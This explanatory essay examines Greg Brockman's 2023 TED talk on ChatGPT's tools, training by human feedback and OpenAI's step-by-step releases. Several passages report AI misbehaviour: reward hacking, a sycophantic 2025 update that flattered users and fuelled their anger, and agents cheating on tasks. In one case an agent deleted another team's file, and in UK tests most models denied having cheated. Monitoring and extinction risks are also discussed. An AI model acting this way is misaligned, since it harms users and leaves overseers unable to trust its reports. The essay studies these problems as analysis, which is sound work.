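# Greg Brockman's 2023 TED talk and the case for releasing AI step by step

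## What did Greg Brockman show and say at TED in 2023?

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 18 April 2023 he spent half an hour on stage in Vancouver at TED, an annual conference of short talks. He demonstrated ChatGPT features that most users did not yet have. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then questioned him about OpenAI's practice of releasing AI systems to the public early and improving them based on what happens. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and it uses what it learns from each release to make the next, more capable system safer. TED published the talk and the questions together as Brockman and Anderson's *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential* (April 2023).

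Brockman was the first engineer at the payments company Stripe, which he left in 2015 to help start OpenAI, according to The Knowledge Project's *Greg Brockman*. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab, and Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024) gives its founding mission as building general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity. That goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work that people can do. Some researchers define AGI more strictly, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, who requires a system that can do all the cognitive tasks people can do, as Topol reports in *The TED AI Conference*.

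OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A user types a question or an instruction, and a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) writes the reply. GPT-4, the model behind the TED demonstrations, became available to paying subscribers on 14 March 2023, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Nine days later the company announced plugins, which are outside tools, such as a web browser or a shopping service, that ChatGPT can call on a user's behalf.

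A language model on its own can only produce text, so it can write a shopping list but cannot place the order. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes how plugins let the model use outside services. The developer of a service writes a machine-readable description of what it does and how to call it. ChatGPT adds that description to the text the model reads in a conversation, and the model can then call the service whenever the user's request seems to need it. OpenAI presented the gradual rollout as iterative deployment, in which a small group of users would go first while the company studied real use and its risks. Its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. The announcement lists Brockman as a contributor.

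### The session in Vancouver

The conference ran from 17 to 21 April, and Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) places the AI session on Tuesday. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spoke at that session, wrote in *TED, AI, and the test of time* (2024) that the 2023 conference was the first TED with AI as a central focus.

Brockman spoke first, and the speakers after him disagreed about AI. They appear here in the order that Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) gives. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called current systems "shockingly stupid" about common sense and ethics. Marcus argued for global oversight of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants AI development shut down, warned of human extinction; Anderson had invited him only days earlier, according to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*. Alexandr Wang, head of the data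 company Scale AI, urged the United States and its allies to adopt military AI faster than their adversaries. Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy, spoke last and presented a chatbot tutor that his organisation had developed with OpenAI.

Brockman had the most time. TED lists his recording, which includes Anderson's questions, at just over 30 minutes, compared with 16 for Choi, 14 for Marcus and about ten and a half for Yudkowsky.

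Most people in the hall raised a hand to say that AI excited them, and most also raised a hand to say that it scared them. Axios took this as a reflection of a wider split in society, though TED attendees are a poor sample of society. Brockman began by telling the audience that OpenAI hears from people who are excited, concerned or both, "and honestly, that's how we feel."

### A meal, a shopping list and a tweet

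In the first demonstration, ChatGPT used several tools in one conversation. Brockman asked it to suggest a meal for after the conference and draw a picture of it. ChatGPT wrote a menu and a description of the dish, then sent the description to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which produced the picture. Brockman stressed that the demonstration was live and that he did not know what would appear.

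He opened a small panel on the screen to show the exact instruction ChatGPT had sent to DALL-E, which was an ordinary written prompt like one a person might type. His main point about the design was that users can check what the model did and correct it because it operates its tools through readable text.

Next he told ChatGPT to save the meal for later, using a new memory tool. He then asked for a shopping list for "the tasty thing I was suggesting earlier" and a tweet to the TED audience, without naming the dish or the tools. ChatGPT had to recover the meal from memory, send the ingredients to the grocery service Instacart and draft the tweet, which went out through the automation service Zapier, according to Cool Hunting.

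Brockman stayed in charge at two points in the demonstration. The Instacart list opened on an ordinary page where he could still change the quantities by hand, which he took as a sign that conventional interfaces would survive. The tweet remained a draft until he clicked "run". "We're the manager," he said, able to inspect the AI's work and change it. A mistaken tweet does no harm until someone approves it, but this safeguard depends on that person reading the draft.

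Brockman then explained how OpenAI trains the model using people's ratings of its answers, and had ChatGPT fact-check one of its own claims on the web.

### The spreadsheet and the missing months

The last demonstration was a harder test of the manager's role because the model made a mistake. Brockman uploaded a spreadsheet of about 167,000 AI papers from the past 30 years of arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. ChatGPT had access to a Python interpreter, which let it write and run programs. The file had a name, column headings and raw data, but no explanation of them. The model used general knowledge to work out what the columns meant, for instance that one column of whole numbers showed how many authors each paper had.

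Brockman said he did not know what to ask, so he asked for "exploratory graphs" and let the model choose which ones. It proposed and made three: the number of authors per paper (most commonly about three), the number of papers per year, and a word cloud of the titles.

The second graph was misleading. It showed the number of papers climbing steeply for years and then collapsing in 2023, but the data stopped at about 13 April and the model had plotted the partial year as if it were complete. Only 28% of the year had passed by then, so even if researchers had kept posting at the 2022 rate, the 2023 figure would be little more than a quarter of the 2022 one.

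Brockman typed a complaint that this was unfair and told the model to find what percentage of the 2022 papers had appeared by 13 April and use that to project 2023. If a share *s* of the 2022 papers had appeared by 13 April 2022, and *N* papers had appeared by the same date in 2023, the estimate for the whole of 2023 is *N*/*s*. This assumes that papers arrive in the same seasonal pattern each year, which is reasonable for a rough chart. The model wrote the code and redrew the graph. It also changed the graph's title to match, which Brockman had not requested.

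He said he had wanted the model to notice the problem itself, though he allowed that this might be asking too much. The episode is fairly encouraging about human oversight, within limits. Brockman caught the error at a glance because everyone in the room knew the date and a sudden collapse of AI research in 2023 was absurd. He could also have inspected the Python code, but he did not need to. A wrong but plausible number, such as a miscounted column of authors, would not have stood out on the chart, and someone would have had to read the code to find it.

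### The dog and the two vets

To illustrate how people might use the technology, Brockman told a story about a sick dog. After a vet advised waiting to see what happened, the owner gave the dog's blood tests and medical records to GPT-4. The reply included a disclaimer that it was not a vet, advice to talk to a professional, and some hypotheses. The owner took these to a second vet, who used them to save the dog's life. Brockman cautioned that such systems are imperfect and that people should not rely on them too much, but said the owner, the vet and ChatGPT had together reached an outcome "that would not have happened otherwise."

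In the account the owner had posted on Twitter on 25 March 2023, people did rather more of the work. GPT-4 suggested that something else might be causing the dog's anaemia, and when he asked what it could be, it gave him a list. In the posts reproduced in The Decoder's *GPT-4 saves doggo's life*, he then narrowed the list himself, because one test had ruled out other infections and an ultrasound had ruled out internal bleeding. That left immune-mediated haemolytic anaemia, a disease in which the body attacks its own red blood cells. According to Notebookcheck, the second vet thought this diagnosis was possible, and tests confirmed it.

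The model supplied a useful list, and people with test results used it to reach a diagnosis. This supports Brockman's description of ChatGPT as a brainstorming partner. His claim about what would otherwise have happened is much weaker, because the owner himself called the disease very common, and a second vet might well have thought of it unprompted. One success also doesn't show how often owners get bad advice. The American Animal Hospital Association's *Decoding Dog Symptoms* describes nearly the same division of roles as Brockman's story. It accepts that chatbots can help owners prepare questions, but warns that they cannot reliably diagnose a dog and that wrong answers can delay a visit to the vet.

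Brockman concluded that getting AI right "is going to require participation from everyone" in deciding where AI fits into society and in setting rules for what it will and won't do. People must first understand the technology to do this, and he gave that as one of the reasons OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

This argument has a gap, because using a chatbot can teach people what it does well and badly but does not give them a say over the rules. The only channel from users to the company that Brockman described in the talk was the thumbs-down button, which users press to flag a weak answer. OpenAI's staff then decide what to do about it. Brockman closed by restating OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Marcus wrote a year later that he no longer saw this as the company's mission, citing its failure to pay most of the creators whose work it uses.

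### What became of the tools

The plugins that TED billed as unreleased were already partly available. OpenAI had announced the browser, the Python interpreter, and the Instacart and Zapier plugins in March and was admitting people from a waiting list. The dates below come from OpenAI's release notes. "Plus" is the paid subscription.

| Tool on stage | When users got it | What came next |
|---|---|---|
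| Plugins from other companies | Waiting list from 23 March 2023; Plus from 12 May 2023 | Closed in spring 2024 |
| Web browser | Plus from 12 May 2023 | Switched off 3 July 2023; back from 27 September |
| Python interpreter | Plus from 6 July 2023 | Renamed Advanced Data Analysis |
| DALL-E pictures in ChatGPT | GPT-4 users from 16 October 2023 | Free users from 8 August 2024 |
| Memory | Small trial from 13 February 2024 | Plus from 29 April 2024, except in Europe and Korea |

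Brockman had promised the picture tool to all ChatGPT users "over upcoming months", but free users waited almost sixteen months. The browser's history is a small example of iterative deployment. OpenAI released it, learned that it sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page on request, withdrew it and brought it back twelve weeks later.

Plugins from other companies did worse. Developers built thousands of them, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in an interview that they lacked "product market fit", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins*. In *ChatGPT plugins don't have PMF*, the programmer Simon Willison reported that he used the browser and the Python interpreter every day but had not kept using any outside plugin. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, as *Plugin Store and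 New Chats With Plugins* records. It replaced plugins with GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users build for a particular purpose.

OpenAI revived the plugin name in July 2026 when it opened a new Plugin Directory. These plugins package instructions and connected apps for particular kinds of work. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs in favour of them, from 11 December 2026 for most business customers, according to its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. GPT-4 left ChatGPT on 30 April 2025, but OpenAI has kept the approval click. When it began letting its agents pay for purchases in November 2026, users had to review the merchant, items and total before authorising the payment, according to its release notes.

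### Anderson's questions

The audience applauded, and a handful of people stood. Anderson called what he had seen amazing "but it's also really scary", and over the next quarter of an hour he pressed Brockman on these points:

- If larger models develop abilities that can surprise their own builders, why is there not a huge risk of something terrible emerging?
- Can Brockman be sure that larger scale and human feedback will lead the systems to truth and wisdom?
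- OpenAI started out as a check on the big technology companies. By releasing ChatGPT it sent them scrambling to catch up, perhaps without proper safeguards. How is that responsible and not reckless?
- Would he open a box that very probably holds something glorious, but carries a one per cent chance of releasing unimaginable evils?
- Is it now everyone's collective job to provide the guardrails for what OpenAI has brought into the world?

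## Can human feedback teach an AI to do what people want?

In his TED talk, Brockman explained how OpenAI teaches a model to act on vague requests like the ones he had been typing. He credited the idea to a 1950 paper by Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer. In Brockman's summary, Turing thought that nobody would ever program the answers directly, and that people should instead build a machine like a human child and have a teacher train it with rewards and punishments.

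### Prediction, then comparison

Brockman said that OpenAI trains ChatGPT in exactly this way, in two steps. The first is to train a model to predict text from the internet, which produces what Turing would have called the child machine. Brockman gave the example of a maths problem with the answer missing. He argued that the model has to solve the problem to predict the answer. But the internet also contains wrong sums, rants and fiction, and a good predictor will continue those with more of the same. Learning to predict text therefore gives a model skills but doesn't teach it which ones a user wants.

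In the second step, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a person says which is best. Brockman claimed that this reinforces both the wording of that answer and the whole process that led to it, so the model can apply what it learned in situations where nobody has given it feedback.

Developers usually turn these comparisons into a score. They train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number *r*, and they assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

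P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

where e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the choices people really made as probable as possible. They then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher.

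The score therefore measures what the raters prefer. If they cannot tell that an answer is wrong, a well-written error will score well.

By 2025 OpenAI's procedure had more parts than Brockman's outline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage between the two steps, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers from people or existing models. The last stage combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the finished model's behaviour.

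### Sal Khan's twenty hours

When OpenAI first showed GPT-4 to Khan Academy, the staff were impressed but found that it did not check students' arithmetic. If a student assumed that one plus one equals three, the model accepted the error. Sal Khan gave 20 hours of his own time to rate answers alongside OpenAI's team, and over a couple of months they taught the model to challenge such mistakes.

Conditions were close to ideal for human feedback because Khan knew what a good tutor does, errors in sums are indisputable, and the team knew which fault it was looking for. But Brockman gave no figures for how often the model still accepted bad sums afterwards. He also said it had learned to push back "in this specific kind of scenario", which is much narrower than learning to tell users in general when they are mistaken.

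Brockman compared the thumbs-down button to the bat signal, the searchlight that summons Batman. When the button is used this way, the user only has to flag a problem, and people at OpenAI can then work out what a good answer would have been.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Brockman gave the example of a parent who tells a child to clean a room and then inspects only the floor. The child may learn to stuff all the toys in the closet. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* had already described a similar problem in December 2016, when an AI agent prioritized collecting its reward signal over other measures of success, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

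### Judging a summary without reading the book

Brockman conceded that feedback gets harder to give as tasks get harder. Anyone can correct a model's wrong sum, but judging a summary of a book requires reading the book, and "no one wants to do that." A rater who skips the book can only judge whether the summary is clear and plausible, so those are the qualities the model learns.

Brockman's remedy was to have AI help people check AI. He showed an answer in which GPT-4 said that two months had passed between two blog posts, one on unsupervised learning and one on learning from human feedback. He then gave the model a web browser and told it to fact-check the claim. It wrote out its reasoning while it searched for a publication date, searched again, opened a post and provided citations. The correct answer was two months and one week. Brockman added that a person who uses the tool this way also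 produces data for training another AI.

The demonstration worked because an answer about dates is much quicker to confirm than to find, and anyone can click on a citation and read the date. A book summary is harder to check, because a citation can show that a statement is in the book but not that the summary left out an important chapter. A model that got the book wrong the first time may also get it wrong when it checks.

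The remedy depends on people being able to see what the model is doing, and Brockman called ChatGPT's tools "very inspectable". One online commenter on the talk doubted this. The commenter thought an ordinary person with programming skills could follow only the calls to outside tools, and expected designers to hide even those once users got used to them. The first point is largely right about the DALL-E demonstration, where the panel showed the instruction the model had sent but not how the model had arrived at it. The fact-checking demonstration showed more, because the model also wrote out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although it judged the new model better aligned overall. As for the commenter's forecast, users still have to approve purchases by OpenAI's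 agents, but they learn little from doing so about why an agent chose a purchase.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Two years after the talk, ChatGPT showed a much worse form of the fault that Khan Academy had noticed. The fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model it had launched the previous May. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and the company saw a possible risk to users' mental health.

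The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. Clicks still showed staff where to look, as in Brockman's account, but now they also pushed the model directly towards answers that people approved of. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks had probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

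To see how this can happen, suppose OpenAI scores each answer for quality and user approval, then takes a weighted sum of the two scores.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The candid answer scores higher, and training makes candour more likely, until approval gets more than 37.5% of the weight. Beyond that point, including when the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model towards flattery. This can happen without any change to the two answers and without anyone deciding that flattery is good. A developer who raises the weight on approval in small steps would see little wrong until the order flips.

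OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the results on its prepared test questions generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their clicks and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because a test of whether people like a model is badly suited to detecting whether it is overly agreeable.

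Some of OpenAI's expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model, warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company gave more weight to the model's good test results than to the testers' vague unease, and it later called this the wrong decision.

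By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily instead, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B results looked good.

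The episode is a strong argument against treating all human feedback alike. Here, experts who spent hours with the model and users who clicked a thumb after one reply gave opposite feedback. Long-term satisfaction should be a better target than clicks, but people can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

### A goal that nobody wrote down

OpenAI could remove the thumbs signal because it knew it had added it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies feedback that no developer deliberately adds. People publish some of what a chatbot writes for them and discard the rest. Developers then train the next model on text from the web, which includes the answers people published. The paper calls this cycle iterative deployment, a narrower use of the term than OpenAI's because it covers only learning from earlier models' output.

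The researchers simulated the cycle with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Rovers it plans the work of robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid. The model tried 1,000 tasks of each kind, and a checker kept only the answers that solved the task. If several answers solved the same task, the researchers kept the one with the shortest plan. They trained the next generation of the model on these answers and the successful ones from earlier generations, and repeated this five times.

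The fifth generation solved 196% more tasks than the original model in Blocksworld, 401% more in Rovers and 196% more in Sokoban, averaged over three runs. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans had up to about 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many longer ones, with up to 35 steps, so the improvement wasn't only in formatting.

Most of the improvement came from selection. In one comparison, the original model solved 52 Blocksworld tasks on average, and the fifth generation solved 154. Without selection, the fifth generation solved only 79, even though it had trained on 4,017 examples instead of 356.

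Corrêa and colleagues also proved that training on selected answers is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Give an answer a reward *R* of 1 if someone keeps it and 0 if they discard it. A standard method called REINFORCE changes the model in the direction

average of *R* × ∇log *p*(answer)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇log *p* is the change to the model that would make it more likely. Discarded answers have *R* = 0 and drop out. What remains is the change that would come from teaching the model to imitate the kept answers, apart from a positive factor that affects only the size of the step. Answers from older generations fit the same proof once each carries a weight for how likely the current model is to produce it.

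Whoever selects the outputs therefore sets a goal for the next model, even if they don't know it. In the experiment, a program selected for valid plans. On the web, millions of users do the selecting for reasons nobody has written down, and their choices could work against the developer's safety training. If people like to share replies that flatter them, the next model will learn from flattering replies.

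The proof covers any rule for keeping or discarding answers, but the experiment tested only an easy one. It had no real users, the checker made no mistakes about what counted as a solution, and the researchers measured progress on the same tasks that supplied the training data. The design is reasonable for their question, which was whether a model could improve by learning from its own successes. It is still an open question how strongly users' choices influence a commercial model, among everything else in its training.

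### "Where we're headed"

Yejin Choi doubted that the existing approach would produce AI that does what people want. She argued that bigger models alone would not be enough, that AI systems need a different architecture, and that people must teach them common sense and human values. Axios reports that she compared relying on bigger models to trying to reach the moon by making the world's tallest building an inch taller at a time.

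Anderson put the critics' view to Brockman by asking whether human feedback would lead AI to truth and wisdom. "The short answer is yes, I believe that is where we're headed," Brockman replied. As evidence, he said people had been claiming for 70 years that neural networks would not work and had not been right yet. He thought the way to find the technology's limits was to push it.

Choi and Brockman were partly addressing different questions. Choi's objection, as reported, was to size alone, while Brockman was proposing size plus feedback. Brockman's history lesson is also about what neural networks can do, and sceptics who were wrong about that might still be right that the networks would not reliably produce true statements.

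Brockman has the stronger case on ability. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models now complete most of the basic tasks in a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. Those skills are close to what Choi meant by common sense. The report also ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for factual knowledge, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

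Truthfulness has lagged behind. The same tests measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. Astra's rate was 59% at maximum effort, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol's was 55%. A model that knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and had a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance on only 16 questions. Training could easily produce this habit. If a reward signal gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an "I don't know", guessing is always the better policy.

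OpenAI's models do much better on cheating. The security company Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. The table draws on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the fuller figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
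| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, cleared the floor, in Brockman's terms, by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order among the leaders means little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Google has models at both 8.0% and 62.8%, which suggests that cheating depends a lot on how a developer builds and trains a particular model.

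A low score in one set of tests is not conclusive. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

People also disagree about Astra itself. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits it with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", which is close to the distinction in Anderson's question. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. He also quotes a favourable result from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Astra scored 37.6% on the firm's alignment measure, four times the previous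 best, and much of the gain came from tasks where it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

These findings can all be true, because Gray Swan counts clear violations in set scenarios, while Mowshowitz relies on his own impressions and on user reports, most of them negative, about work that breaks no rule but misses the point. Failures of that kind are harder to count and train away than clear violations, because a rater has to know what the user wanted. Sam Altman conceded part of this when he launched the model, saying that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

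## Is releasing AI in steps safer than building it in secret?

Brockman told Anderson that the risk of "something truly terrible" emerging from larger models was a question of degree, scale and timing. He added that integrating AI with the rest of the world can also produce surprises, which was one reason OpenAI released its systems in steps.

### Abilities that nobody put in

Researchers use the word emergence for abilities that appear as a model grows, though its builders did not deliberately put them in. In his conversation with Anderson, Brockman gave an example from OpenAI's early days, when a researcher trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Such a model should learn where commas and nouns go, but this one also learned to tell whether a review was positive or negative, and did so as accurately as any system then available. Brockman said the result convinced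 OpenAI that it had to build larger models and see what happened.

His other example was ChatGPT adding two 40-digit numbers. There are about 10^80 pairs of such numbers, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the model must have learned a method instead of memorising the answers. Yet it often failed when one number had 40 digits and the other 35. A person who can do the first sum can also do the second, so a tester who assumed the same of the model would have overrated it.

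Brockman said OpenAI was getting good at predicting some of these abilities from models 1,000 or 10,000 times smaller. What the company published about GPT-4 supports a narrower claim, and the ratios there refer to the computing used in training. OpenAI trained small models and fitted a curve to their results:

*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

*C* is the computing used, *L* is the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen), *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing was used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest.

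Other abilities didn't follow the trend in earlier models. One test checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. Forecasters also can't plot a curve for an ability they haven't thought of, and Anderson was asking about abilities nobody had thought of.

### The case against the secret build

Brockman's argument for releasing in steps is spread over several answers and rests on five claims:

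1. A company that builds a very powerful system in secret must work out its safety, release it and hope, with one chance to get it right.
2. Real use reveals things that forecasts miss.
3. People need time to adapt and to give their views while the systems are still weak.
4. Holding back does not stop computers and methods from improving, so it stores up a sudden jump.
5. Technologies advance smoothly, so it is possible to manage them one step at a time.

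Brockman said he had always found the plan to build AI in secret terrifying and that gradual release was "the only other path that I see". But a company can take a path in between by letting its own staff use a model first, then a few outside testers, and learning from both before the public gets it. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI waited six months between completing GPT-4 and launching it.

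Brockman used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, as evidence that use reveals problems that forecasts miss. The company had feared that people would mainly use it to spread misinformation and tip elections, but the most common abuse was Viagra spam. We can learn little from this about the most harmful misuse, because a single successful campaign to tip an election could matter more than millions of spam messages. The 2025 GPT-4o update is better evidence, because it did well in OpenAI's tests but users found within days that it was too flattering.

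Yudkowsky's appearance at the conference, where he was Brockman's fiercest critic, lends some support to the claim about time to adapt. He had been working on the dangers of advanced AI since 2001, and TED had him speak less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Brockman told Anderson that they would not be having their debate if the technology were not out there, and he was probably right.

### Pandora's box

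Brockman said he would "absolutely not" open Anderson's box, with its one per cent chance of unimaginable evils. He recalled asking himself, in a hotel room in Puerto Rico soon after OpenAI was founded, whether he would want Pandora's box to be five years away or 500. He thought five might be better for him personally, but he chose 500 because people would have more time to get it right.

But he did not think he had that choice, because the whole industry was producing faster computers and better algorithms, whatever OpenAI did. Brockman would prefer a long delay, but he defends gradual release because he thinks such a delay is impossible. If he is wrong about that, his own reasoning favours waiting. A delay of two or three years might also be feasible even if one of 500 years is not.

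Taking small steps reduces the danger only if the company learns from each one. Suppose a company replaces one box carrying a 1% risk with ten boxes carrying 0.1% each. The chance that at least one of them releases the evils is 1 − 0.999^10, which is still about 1%. If the company learns enough from each box to halve the risk of the next, the total falls to about 0.2%.

### How big a jump would a pause cause?

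Brockman objected that waiting creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and methods that would allow a sudden jump in AI ability once someone combined them. People would have had no time to adjust, and they would have no way of knowing what safety precautions that person had taken.

The size of the jump depends on how fast the computing available for training grows during the pause. Suppose it triples every year, and developers stop building larger models for two years. The first model after the pause could use 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing as the last one before it. If the pause also discourages people from buying chips, and usable computing grows by only 30% a year, the jump is 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7 times, which is smaller than one year's growth without a pause.

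Brockman assumed something like the first case and gave no figures. His assumption is reasonable if only one company stops, since its rivals will keep buying chips. It is much less reasonable for a general halt, because companies buy AI chips largely to train and run larger models. Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs that would include tracking all AI chip sales, though he did not expect it to happen. Better methods could still accumulate under such a ban, so some overhang would remain.

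Releasing models also affects how fast the stock grows. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT was a "starting gun" for a massive increase in spending on language models.

Brockman used the overhang argument to defend releasing AI in steps, but the argument is about how AI is built. A company that trained a larger model every few months and released none of them would leave no computing power idle, yet the public would still face a sudden jump when the company finally released one. The case for releasing in steps therefore depends on his separate claim that society needs time to adapt.

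### Were nuclear weapons a smooth advance?

Brockman supported his last claim with the example of nuclear weapons. He said that progress in capability had been "quite smooth over time", although people describe the weapons as a leap from zero to one.

The research group AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology by calculating how many years the earlier rate of progress would have needed to reach the new level. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the first nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram. In an illustration from Grace (2015), a weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up a little over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later.

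The evidence on cost supports Brockman's case better. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and excluding development, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, but the figures show no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar.

Such leaps are historical exceptions, as Grace notes, so Brockman's generalisation may hold for most technologies even though he illustrated it with one of the worst possible cases. The bomb also doesn't show that AI will leap, because it drew on nuclear energy, which is vastly greater than the chemical energy in ordinary explosives, and AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* finds no obvious equivalent in AI. But even progress that is smooth by any measure gives people no time to adapt if they cannot see it. The United States built the bomb in secret, and most of the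 world learned of it when one destroyed Hiroshima.

### One critical try

Later in the same session, Yudkowsky argued against relying on trial and error, the idea that makes gradual release attractive. He thought people could probably learn to make a superhuman AI safe if they had unlimited time and retries, as scientists usually assume they do. But he argued that with an AI smarter than humanity, a failed attempt kills everyone, so "we do not get to learn from our mistakes and try again".

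His argument assumes only that an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ in important ways from the weaker ones before it, so methods that worked on the weaker systems could fail on the first system where failure is fatal. He did not claim to know how the disaster would happen. In the example of the ten boxes, the company would learn a lot from the first nine, but those lessons would not apply to the tenth.

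Brockman argued that people should build up a track record with these machines, supervising each harder kind of task properly before moving on to the next. This works if dangerous behaviour first appears in a mild form, but a track record is much less reassuring if a model behaves well only while it is too weak to misbehave.

OpenAI later denied that there would be such a break between weak and dangerous systems. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, contrasts two views of progress. If progress is discontinuous, AGI arrives in one leap, and developers can only rehearse for it by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. If progress is continuous, the first AGI is one of a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it had moved from the first view to the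 second, and that deployment therefore "aids rather than opposes safety".

The company qualified its case, conceding part of Yudkowsky's point. It called lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future systems. It also said it might have to limit a risky model to trusted users or secure settings, or release only tools that the model had developed.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of its old, overcautious approach. It announced the language model in February 2019 but at first withheld it for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in discussions about the release, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally, "with lessons shared at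 each step", and that none of its caution came from thinking of AGI as a sudden leap.

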